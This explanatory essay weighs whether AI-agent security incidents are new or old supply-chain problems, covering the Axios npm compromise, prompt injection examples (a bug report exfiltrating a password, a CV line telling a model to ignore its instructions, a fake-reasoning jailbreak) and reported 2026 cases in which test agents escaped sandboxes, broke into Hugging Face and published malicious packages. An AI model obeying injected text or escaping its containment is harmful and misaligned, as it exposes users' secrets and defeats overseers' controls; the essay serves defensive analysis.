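# Are AI-agent security incidents a new problem or an existing software supply-chain problem?

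## Supply-chain attacks, AI agents and the question between them

A software supply chain is the outside code, tools, accounts and build steps that go into a piece of software. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into an outside component, or takes over the tools and accounts used to build and release it. The victims' own machines then fetch and run the malicious code as part of something the victims chose to install. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. By 2026, many programmers had given agents access to the same machines, accounts and package stores that supply-chain attackers had targeted for years.

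There are therefore two ways to interpret security incidents that involve agents. The first is that they are supply-chain attacks on a new kind of software, and existing defences apply. The second is that agents have a weakness earlier software lacked, because they can follow text that an attacker wrote or start an attack with no attacker present. A company that accepts the first interpretation will focus on controlling which packages it installs, while one that accepts the second will focus on restricting what its agents can access.

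### How a program comes to run strangers' code

A JavaScript program that fetches web pages usually borrows the code to do so. Outside code that a program needs is called a dependency, and a tool fetches it automatically from a registry, a public store of packages. The main registry is npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that npm has more than 3.57 million packages and about 7 billion downloads a week. Anyone can open an account and publish there. The researchers found that 80.3% of the malicious packages they examined used no technique to evade detection, which they attribute to the lack of any compulsory scan before publication.

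A programmer chooses a package but rarely looks at its dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped 676,539 npm packages and found that anyone who installed an average one was implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can release new versions. The data end in April 2018, so the numbers are out of date, but packages still depend on one another in this way.

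The programmer doesn't always pick the version either. A project lists its dependencies in a file called package.json, each with an exact version or a range. If the range is "1.14.0 or any later compatible release" and somebody publishes 1.14.1 tonight, tomorrow's install may well fetch it without anyone choosing it. A lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, prevents this until someone regenerates it. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that it also keeps out security fixes until then.

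According to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022), the package manager first installs a package's dependencies by the same procedure, then downloads the package, unpacks it, and finally runs any install scripts. An install script is code in a package that runs when the package is installed, before anyone uses it. Legitimate packages use these scripts for setup, such as downloading files that did not fit in the package. Under npm's old default, they ran automatically with the user's full privileges, so they could read files, open network connections and read the environment variables where build systems often keep passwords. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 2.2% of npm packages had an install script. Attackers have used them much more often. Of the malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review covering several registries,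 56% acted on installation and 43% only when the program later ran.

GitHub, which runs npm, has since changed the default so that npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has put that package on a list of allowed ones (*Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). It released the change in version 12 in July 2026 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026), a little over three months after the case below.

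Much of this is automated. Software companies run build servers that fetch a project's dependencies, then assemble, test and sign the program, often every time a programmer changes the shared code. These servers need credentials, such as a publishing token (a secret that lets its holder release new versions of a package) or the certificate that marks a finished program as genuine. Malicious code in a dependency runs on the same server that holds these credentials.

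### The Axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group. On 31 March 2026, npm served two malicious versions of Axios for around three hours. Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, later published a post-mortem. Solar Designer (2026) copied its main parts to a public security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

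It began about two weeks earlier, when somebody posing as the founder of a company contacted Saayman. They had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a real workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service, with channels full of shared LinkedIn posts and what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's team and other open-source maintainers. Then they arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed what he thought was a part of Teams, but it was a remote access trojan, malware that lets an outsider operate the machine, and it gave the attacker his npm credentials.

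A new package named plain-crypto-js appeared on npm at 05:57 UTC on 30 March. At 00:21 the next morning, the attacker released Axios 1.14.1, which listed plain-crypto-js as a new dependency, and at around 01:00 released 0.30.4 with the same change. The two releases covered both of Axios's version lines, so a project on either line could receive one if its version range allowed the next small update.

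Outside observers noticed at about 01:00 as well. Users filed reports on the Axios project's GitHub page, but the attacker deleted them. According to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*, the attacker had access to the GitHub account as well as the npm one. At 01:38 another Axios collaborator proposed marking the bad versions as deprecated, told the community about the deleted reports and contacted npm directly. The malicious versions were removed at 03:15, and plain-crypto-js at 03:29. Version 1.14.1 therefore had an exposure window (the time between a malicious version's release and its removal) of 2 hours 54 minutes. Roughly 40 minutes of that passed before anyone noticed, and the rest was spent getting the versions taken down.

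No line of Axios's source code imports the added package, according to GitLab's *GMS-2026-69* (2026), an entry in the company's advisory database. The package existed solely to run its install script. Larsen and colleagues found that the script checks whether the machine runs Windows, macOS or Linux and downloads a matching backdoor from the attacker's server. It then tries to delete itself and to replace the package.json that names it with a clean copy, so that someone who looked through the folder later might find nothing wrong. The backdoor contacts its server every 60 seconds for instructions and can list files and run commands. GitLab's *GHSA-fw8c-xr5c-95f9* (2026), the entry for Axios itself, therefore recommends treating any system that ran an install in the window as fully compromised. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations in *Supply Chain Compromise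 Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) to replace every credential that might have been exposed on such a system.

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. They base this on the backdoor's similarity to the group's earlier malware and on overlapping servers. Google sells security services, and outsiders can't easily check this kind of attribution, but it doesn't affect the account of how the attack worked.

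*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated OpenAI workflow for signing Mac applications downloaded and executed the malicious version, Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and Codex as OpenAI's software. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, but revoked it anyway and required Mac users to update. It said the root cause was a misconfiguration in the workflow, which referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of a fixed identifier and set no minimum age for new packages.

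Nothing in this sequence required an AI agent. Saayman does not say how the impostors copied the founder's likeness, and AI image tools may have helped with that. But once the attackers had reached his computer, they used stolen credentials, a dependency list and an install script. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a close precedent from July 2018, when an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to release a version of the npm package eslint-scope whose install script tried to send users' local files to a remote server. Other supply-chain attacks have used different methods of entry. In 2020 intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, affecting about 18,000 organisations. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library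 common on Linux systems. A contributor had planted it after spending some two years earning the maintainer's trust.

### Agents, skills and injected text

Codex, whose signing certificate was within the malware's reach, is an AI agent that writes and runs code on a programmer's behalf. Such an agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called the harness. The harness sends the model standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, all as text. The model also returns text. If that text is a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

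Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads an error about a missing package, runs npm's install command and tries again. That command could have fetched the malicious version of Axios in the early hours of 31 March, just as it could have if the programmer had typed it.

Users can extend an agent with add-ons such as skills and MCP servers. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular job, such as filling in a type of form. An MCP server gives agents tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It might let an agent search a company's email or query a database. Both kinds of add-on commonly come from strangers, as packages do, but they also contain prose for the model to read, so a harmful skill may consist of a paragraph of English.

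In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. This works because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text. For example, an agent that handles bug reports for a public software project might be able to read the project's private settings file, which contains a password, and post public comments. A stranger files a report about a crash and writes in the last paragraph that whoever handles the report should first paste the settings file into a comment to help with diagnosis. If the model treats that sentence as part of its task, the agent opens the file and posts the password publicly. The stranger can then read the password without having had access to the file or broken into any system.

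Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with privileges that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that contained the billing file. A user named that file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The problem therefore predates AI agents, although the stranger in the bug-report example needed only an ordinary sentence, not a flaw in how the program handled file names.

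### Four roles

"AI agent compromise" is a poor label because it lumps together all the quite different ways an agent can be involved in a security incident.

The agent's own software may be the *compromised product*, in which case the attack can work without the language model doing anything. If the Axios malware had stolen OpenAI's certificate, the attacker could have signed a fake Codex that looked genuine. This category also includes a malicious package among an agent's dependencies and a skill whose script steals passwords when it runs.

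A *misled deputy* is an agent tricked by text into acting for the attacker, like the one that pasted the settings file. A skill belongs in this category when its written instructions cause the harm. The same skill can therefore fall into either category, depending on which part of it did the damage.

In other cases, the attacker already has code running on a machine and uses an agent installed there. For example, malware that arrived through an install script might start a coding agent that the owner has left logged in and prompt it to search the disk for credentials. The agent is the *malware's tool* and played no part in letting the attacker in. It is unclear how much the agent adds to what the malware could have done alone.

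Finally, the agent may be the *initiator*. In the course of a task from its user or developer, it attacks a system that it had no permission to touch. Nobody has tampered with its software or planted text for it to read. This role least resembles Axios because there is no outside attacker to look for, although the agent may take steps that human intruders have used for decades.

### The replacement test

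One way to test how much of an incident is new is to replace the agent with a person or an ordinary script, keep everything else the same, and see whether the attack still works as often and as fast. If it does, the agent was incidental and the case belongs with Axios. If the attack fails, it needed something the agent supplied. A third result, which may prove common, is that the attack still works but succeeds less often or takes longer. In that case the agent has changed the scale of an old problem, and how much that matters depends on the size of the change.

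The question is usually quick to answer for the compromised product. OpenAI's signing workflow, for example, was an ordinary script, and the malicious version of Axios still ran in it.

The misled deputy is harder, because the result depends on whether a script or a person replaces the agent. A script that sorts bug reports by keyword would not act on the stranger's request, because it doesn't follow instructions written in prose. A person would understand the request and might fall for it. Saayman fell for something comparable, but only after two weeks of preparation tailored to him, with a counterfeit company, a staffed chat workspace and a live meeting. Few people would publish a password because a stranger asked them to in the last paragraph of a bug report. The fair substitute is whoever or whatever would have done the job without the agent, and for reading and answering bug reports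 that is a person. The comparison then depends on how often a given text misleads an agent, how often it would mislead an employee, and what each attempt requires of the attacker. Sometimes nobody would have done the job at all, because it was only worth doing once an agent could do it cheaply. In that case the opening for the attack exists because of the agent, even if a person doing the same job would have been just as easily misled.

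Instead of an AI agent, the malware could have used a script that searches for files by name and pattern, as credential thieves have long done. If the script would have found the same passwords just as quickly, the agent added little.

When the agent is the initiator, the better question is whether the attack would have begun with a script or a person in its place. Asking whether the attack would still work is misleading, because a skilled person could carry out most of the same steps. A script does what its author wrote, and most employees who hit an obstacle in an assigned task do not break into another company's computers.

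Readers can often tell from a single incident report whether an attack would have worked without an agent, but the report seldom has the counts or experiments needed to tell whether it would have worked as often or as fast. The test works better when applied to each step of an incident than to the incident as a whole. Suppose that injected text leads an agent to reveal a publishing token, that the thief uses the token to release a poisoned package, and that the package's install script runs on thousands of build servers. A keyword script in the agent's place would have stopped the attack at the first step, but the second and third steps would have worked just as well in 2018.

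## The case that this is an existing supply-chain problem

Mario Vuksan (2026) says nearly all of 2026's AI agent incidents "ran through the software supply chain". He thinks the models' capabilities had little to do with it. His opinion piece on the security news site CyberScoop, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, recommends inspecting packages, model files and other software for hidden malware. Vuksan is chief executive of ReversingLabs, which sells that kind of inspection, so his cases need checking.

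The main incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running those models escaped from their sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. They used a flaw in the internal server that supplied them with packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Vuksan also cites a Claude model, made by Anthropic, that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a similar test. In May, RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language, received more than 2,000 packages that researchers have attributed to OpenAI agents. RubyGems removed over 500 as malicious, though OpenAI says its agents were doing harmless tasks. In a campaign that ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, a coding agent added a malicious dependency to a cryptocurrency project.

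### From the cases to the conclusion

The argument that these cases show an existing problem depends on three claims: the way into or out of the system was a package, a registry or a model file; the weakness there is older than agents; and a remedy that security teams already knew about would have stopped the attack. If all three hold for most incidents, a company needs to finish security work it should have been doing anyway, rather than create a new discipline for agents.

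Two SC Media articles add to Vuksan's evidence about the route. *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reviewed the AI incidents disclosed between July and September 2026 and picked out three as especially serious. These were the Hugging Face break-in, the malicious PyPI package and two waves of self-spreading malware that infected more than 200 packages. All three involved a registry or the software that supplies packages. In another test in July, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent offered code containing malware to a real open-source project, according to *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

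The weaknesses are mostly old too. In the PyPI case, the agent found setup instructions that named a package nobody had published, so it published one under that name. People have long registered package names that they expect others to install by mistake, such as a misspelling of a popular package or the name of a company's private one. ReversingLabs (2026) lists both tricks among those that attackers used in 2025. Early that year, Vuksan's team found malicious model files on Hugging Face, compressed in a format that the site's scanner couldn't open. They contained a reverse shell, a common kind of malware that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. Andrew Nesbitt writes in *Package security defenses for AI agents* (2026) that agents inherit "all the old package security problems". He adds that they install packages faster than anyone can review them. That speed makes an existing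 problem bigger rather than creating a new one.

The evidence for the remedies is harder to interpret. ReversingLabs detected 43% less malware on PyPI in 2025 than the year before, and 60% less on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software. Both registries had been investing in controls such as compulsory two-factor login and trusted publishing, in which a known build system releases a package using a short-lived credential instead of a stored token. On npm, which adopted such controls more slowly, malicious activity more than doubled. This suggests that the controls work, although the figures are one vendor's detections and the registries differ in other ways, such as size, with npm by far the largest. ReversingLabs also thinks that the controls pushed attackers towards registries with fewer of them, and its total detections across all registries rose by 73%. These controls may therefore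 protect a registry without reducing attacks overall, at least while attackers have an easier target.

### Add-on stores and npm's early years

The stores that distribute add-ons for agents look like an easier target. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) argues that these stores have repeated npm's early mistakes. It cites a test in which the security company OX Security submitted a malicious sample entry to eleven marketplaces for MCP servers, and nine accepted it without any review. In June 2026, another security firm got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and the skill reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. The scanners found nothing because the skill loaded its payload later, from a link whose contents the firm could change after the check. Makers of malicious browser extensions have used the same trick for years.

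npm launched in 2010 but did not offer two-factor login until 2017, and only in 2022 did it require this of its most popular packages. Provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built, arrived in 2023 and trusted publishing in 2025. Badlani and Bansal work on security at Figma and Webflow, neither of which is a security vendor. They think agent stores could adopt all of these controls now instead of spending another fifteen years on the same lessons. In their view, agent add-ons belong to the same category of risk as packages and simply lack the controls.

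They do concede that an agent may choose and load an add-on while it is working, so a company can't rely on a list it checked beforehand, and that most of the scanning tools companies own don't detect the add-on when it loads. They also argue that a malicious skill can do far more damage than a malicious package, because the agent already has its user's access to email, files and internal systems. This overstates the difference, because install scripts also had the user's full privileges under npm's old default. The difference is clearer for an office worker whose computer has never run npm but whose agent is logged in to a dozen services.

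npm's history is also a problem for the claim that known remedies would have worked. The registry had all of these controls by March 2026, and an attacker still managed to release the malicious versions of Axios. Badlani and Bansal themselves describe an attack in May on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The maintainers used two-factor login, and nobody stole their credentials. The attackers instead published 84 malicious versions through the project's own build system, which duly gave them valid provenance attestations. An agent store that caught up with npm tomorrow would be much safer than it is today, but it would still have npm's problems.

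### The agent as an insider

In TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, published in October 2026, Adenike Cosgrove compares agents to employees. An agent usually runs with the access of whoever set it up, so the same agent poses a different risk when a finance director sets it up than when a summer intern does. She classifies this as insider risk, the harm that people with legitimate access can do through malice or carelessness. Cosgrove is chief marketing officer of Mimecast, which sells email security and software for managing insider risk.

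She argues that companies can keep much of what they already do. Monitoring that flags an employee's unusual behaviour should also flag a hijacked agent, and when companies cancel a departing employee's access, they should be able to do the same for any agents that employee set up. She is less confident about the tools, writing, "The model extends. The tooling does not." Software that stops staff from sending out confidential files is designed for people moving files at human speed, and agents don't handle data that way. Access controls limit what an agent can reach but don't show what it does within those limits. A vendor has a reason to say this, since customers whose tools don't transfer have to buy new ones, but the point about file transfers is plausible regardless.

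The comparison with employees works well for access but less well for instructions. Cosgrove acknowledges that an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal an employee's credentials, because the agent already has them. Employees also fall for deceptive emails, but companies can train and discipline them.

Her argument is also not really about the supply chain. A company that accepted it would review what its agents can access, but might leave its package controls unchanged. McKerchar, who works for the security vendor Sophos, also describes an old problem in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He sees the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure of containment, and says that security basics from three decades ago still decided the outcome. Vuksan, Cosgrove and McKerchar therefore disagree about which old problem this is, though they all consider it an old one.

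### What six security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware and communicate over ordinary networks, so they face many of the same threats as other computer systems.

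In an appendix, the agencies list what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. Most of the list would have been familiar to a security team in 2020. It includes least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs), credentials that expire when a job ends, and supply-chain checks on third-party dependencies. The agencies also refer readers to established frameworks for secure software development.

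They sort the risks from agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected agents and tools, and accountability. Most of their material on outside components comes under structure, where they warn that attackers may publish tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that agents may load new packages while running. These risks closely resemble the registry attacks described above.

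Privileges get more attention. In one hypothetical scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. A supply-chain check might have caught the compromised tool, but tighter privileges would have limited the damage even if nobody caught it or the attacker had got in another way.

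The agencies acknowledge that existing frameworks may not cover everything. The risks with the least precedent are in the behaviour group. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. They also warn that some AI systems behave differently during tests or conceal what they have found. They think that management rules designed for human staff don't always suit agents, and that the standards and security tools for agents are still immature. They add that existing catalogues of attacks may miss some that are "unique to agentic AI".

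CISA, which co-wrote the guidance, said in its announcement that the new risks include "privilege escalation, emergent behaviors, and accountability gaps". The term "privilege escalation", which means gaining more access than one was given, long predates agents. The guidance itself is more carefully worded and says that autonomy and complexity can amplify conventional risks.

Both sides can quote this document, but the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks seems hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are just more software. Nobody gives that advice about databases or email servers, which also depend on outside code and hold sensitive data. If the agencies believed that existing controls were good enough for agents, they would have little reason to recommend such a narrow use. However, the guidance is expert judgement illustrated with invented scenarios,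 and the agencies published it more than two months before the Hugging Face break-in. It can't show how often each kind of risk leads to an actual incident.

The guidance is stronger evidence that agents are an existing security problem than that they are an existing supply-chain problem. In a shorter version, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, tells organisations to apply their existing cyber hygiene and governance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. One of the eight practices it lists is understanding dependencies, while most of the others concern access, credentials, monitoring and planning.

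### How far "nearly all" holds

Anthropic's incidents don't all fit Vuksan's claim about the route. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Only one involved a package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the other two, the models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, using services that required no login, reading credentials from an exposed debugging page and SQL injection (inserting database commands into a field meant for data). They didn't need a package to reach the internet either, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident with the same misconfiguration, and its brief description mentions no package.

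Vuksan mentions all four but uses only the PyPI case to represent them. He also cites, as an example of slow disclosure, an OpenAI agent that accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but he names no package in that case. He refers to eight agent incidents from 2026 in the essay, if Anthropic's are counted separately and the RubyGems uploads are counted as one. A package or registry clearly played a part in four of them. That is a large share, but "nearly all" is too strong even for the cases he chose.

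Vuksan's wording makes his total easier to reach, because he counts any case in which the agent escaped or did its damage through a registry, a dependency or a model file. A long attack has many steps, so it can qualify even when the decisive ones involved something else. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, also depended on login credentials that people had left exposed online and on flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

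Packages are also likely to appear in agent incidents whatever caused them, because programmers use agents to write and run software, which usually means installing packages. In OpenAI's test environment, the package server was one of the few things that some agents could reach, so an agent looking for a way out was likely to try it.

The same case shows that the right remedy depends on the type of supply-chain problem. The agents escaped by exploiting a flaw in the package server itself, Artifactory, rather than by installing a malicious package, according to Fortune (2026). Artifactory's maker, JFrog, has since fixed the flaw. Because Artifactory is outside software that OpenAI relied on, the flaw counts as a supply-chain weakness in a broad sense. But inspecting every package that passed through the server, which Vuksan recommends and his company sells as a service, would not have revealed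 the flaw, since the packages could all have been clean. Isolating the server from the internet or watching its traffic more closely would have been more likely to stop or detect the escape.

### A cause or only a place

Even when an incident ran through the supply chain, the supply chain may not explain why it happened. By the replacement test, an ordinary script in OpenAI's test environment would have installed its packages and finished its job without using the server's flaw. The incident required both a flaw in the server and agents that went looking for one.

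In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Vuksan could best reply that a defender can often manage without knowing the cause. A company that runs agents can't retrain the model, and it may never learn whether an agent misbehaved because of injected text, a careless instruction or something in its training. But it can control what the agent downloads and which networks the agent reaches. If incidents with different causes all pass through the same few places, guarding those places works against all of them. Supply-chain security already works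 this way. Defenders could stop a build server from installing an hour-old version of Axios without knowing why the attackers wanted Axios.

This is a good reply, but it depends on a blocked attacker having few other routes. In early July, before the break-in, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over its package server. It closed the route they had used on 5 and 6 July, but by 9 July an agent had reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same product. Human attackers also look for another way in, as the apparent shift from PyPI to npm suggests, so persistence alone doesn't make agents a new kind of threat. But it does make fixing one weakness at a time a poor defence against them.

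The reply also justifies remedies other than Vuksan's. If the aim is to guard the places that incidents pass through, guarding the network connection matters at least as much as guarding the package registry. At least two of Anthropic's four incidents involved no package to inspect, while Anthropic's own assessment is that a closed internet connection would have prevented all four.

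## The case that agents bring a new problem

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was one of the six agencies that advised organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. But five months earlier, in December 2025, it had published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that language models have a weakness programmers may never be able to remove.

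If he is right, a company could inspect every package its agents install and still be open to attack through an email.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Many websites store records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's staff can look up a customer by typing a name into a box, and the program inserts whatever they type into a prewritten query. Typing `Smith` retrieves every record `WHERE name = 'Smith'`. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query. It then returns every record where the name is blank or 1 equals 1, which is all of them.

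A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the user's text, and sends the text separately. The database parses the query before filling in the placeholder, so the text can't change what the query does. If an attacker enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the database searches for a customer with that literal name and finds nobody. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text or on anyone recognising the attack.

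A language model does not keep instructions separate from data. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that tells a model to score a CV against the job's requirements, then adds the CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, and predicts the next token. It may well prioritize the recruiter's instruction, but only because its training makes that likely.

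Developers try to mark the boundary by labeling outside text and training models to treat it as material, not as instructions. David C thinks these methods can make attacks harder but impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell supports him on the labels. According to Simon Willison's blog collection *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, they found that models seem to pay more attention to the style of a text than to the label around it. In one example, a user made a forbidden request and mentioned wearing a green shirt. The user then added a passage that imitated the model's private reasoning and claimed the rules allowed such requests from anyone wearing green. This could be enough to make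 a model override its training.

David C's argument shows that there is no guarantee against prompt injection, but recent models resist most attempts. In a public challenge that Willison describes, people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three newer models in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent was using auto mode, in which an automatic checker decides whether to allow its actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

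These results are compatible with David C's view that there was "a good chance" nobody would ever fully fix prompt injection, because an attack can become rare without being fully fixed. However, his history of SQL injection is a reason not to wait for prompt injection to become rare. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites still had no protection. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software. This time, companies that are slow to protect themselves won't have a complete fix to adopt later.

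### Hardy's compiler and its repair

Sceptics can reply that this kind of failure is decades old. David C himself suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which adapts Hardy's term. Hardy coined it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) for the compiler that had overwritten the billing records about eleven years earlier.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of permissions. The operating system let it write to its own directory so it could record usage statistics. The user who started it also gave it permission to write to that user's files. When it saved the debugging output, it should have used only the user's permission, but it had no way to specify which permission to use.

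Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse every such request, and somebody would have had to update a list of forbidden files whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities instead of file names. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file cannot supply a capability for that file, so the compiler doesn't need to determine whether the user is honest. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show a similar repair, in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes the open file to the compiler.

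Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. Semgrep sells security tools for programmers, but capabilities would help. The agent that posted a password in reply to a bug report could not have done so without access to the settings file.

An agent often needs the same access an attacker wants to exploit. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders has to read the order records and send emails. Hardy could repair the compiler because separate pieces of its code handled the statistics and the debugging output, so each could use the appropriate permission. In an agent, the model's use of its permissions depends on all the text it has received, including the attacker's. Capabilities therefore limit what a confused model can do, but they don't prevent the attacker's text from affecting how it uses the permissions it has.

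A stricter rule would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. David C calls this attractively simple, but The Record notes that its author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". No known repair for agents is both complete and able to preserve the capabilities they need, as Hardy's repair did for the compiler.

### Text as a dependency

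With AI agents, harmless-looking text in a software supply chain can have effects that once required code. Most packages come with a README, a file that explains how to install and use them. A build server doesn't execute the README, so there has been little need for security tools to inspect it. An agent, however, may read it and follow its instructions.

In *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026), Andrew Nesbitt describes a demonstration in which an MCP tool's description contained hidden commands. An AI assistant that used the tool sent out data from a private code repository. Misleading package descriptions are an old problem, but Nesbitt points out that agents treat them as instructions as well as data.

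Malicious text can look ordinary. Willison imagines a package whose documentation tells readers to use a named program to fetch some model files before they run the tests. That program is a malicious package that steals whatever data it can reach. The instruction looks like thousands of legitimate ones, so a human programmer might follow it too, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it.

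Harmful instructions can also spread from one document to another. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy found a way to hide instructions in a Word document so that Microsoft's Copilot copied them into new documents that used it as a source. Each new document could then pass them on in the same way. Word viruses did something similar in the 1990s using macros, small programs stored inside documents. Microsoft was eventually able to block macros in files from the internet because Word can distinguish macros from text, but the harmful part of Måløy's attack is itself text.

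Signatures and hashes are less useful against this kind of attack. A signature shows who approved a file, and a hash, a short value computed from the contents, shows that nobody has changed it since. Neither shows that the code is safe, and TanStack's malicious releases had valid attestations. But someone who distrusts a piece of code can read it or run it in isolation, and the programming language defines what each command means. The effect of a paragraph of text on an agent depends on the agent's model, other instructions and tools, and can differ even between two runs of the same agent. A reviewer who sees no harm in a test may therefore learn little about what a customer's agent will do.

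Agents also take in far more text that needs checking. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) contrasts ordinary programs, whose dependencies developers declare and verify before release, with agents, which collect theirs while they work. It counts the documents an agent retrieves as dependencies. The contrast is overstated, since a loose version range can also let unreviewed code into an ordinary program. But a customer's email is not a dependency in the usual sense, and a lock file cannot fix its contents in advance.

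### How OWASP divides the risks

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a December 2025 guide to the main security risks from agents, lists the two problems separately, with "agent goal hijack" first and "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" fourth. The announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot, as an example of goal hijack, and an exploit involving an MCP server for GitHub as an example of a supply-chain vulnerability.

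The division is less clear in the examples. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak in which an attacker emails hidden instructions to a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. In its GitHub example, the attacker writes metadata or parameters that cause an MCP tool to suggest further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. The text arrives by email in one case and through a tool in the other, but in both the harm occurs because the agent obeys it. Nesbitt found package-related scenarios in all ten of OWASP's categories.

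The remedies are easier to tell apart. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), by a member of the list's review board, summarises OWASP's recommendations. For supply-chain weaknesses, OWASP recommends checking where components come from and pinning each one to an exact version. For goal hijack, it recommends treating all natural-language input as untrusted and checking what the user and agent intend before any high-impact action. Pinning doesn't work for inputs such as emails, because a company can't fix their content in advance. However, the board member, who co-wrote a book on supply-chain security, thinks many of that field's older principles still apply, and SC Media reports that OWASP's advice keeps returning to supply-chain discipline.

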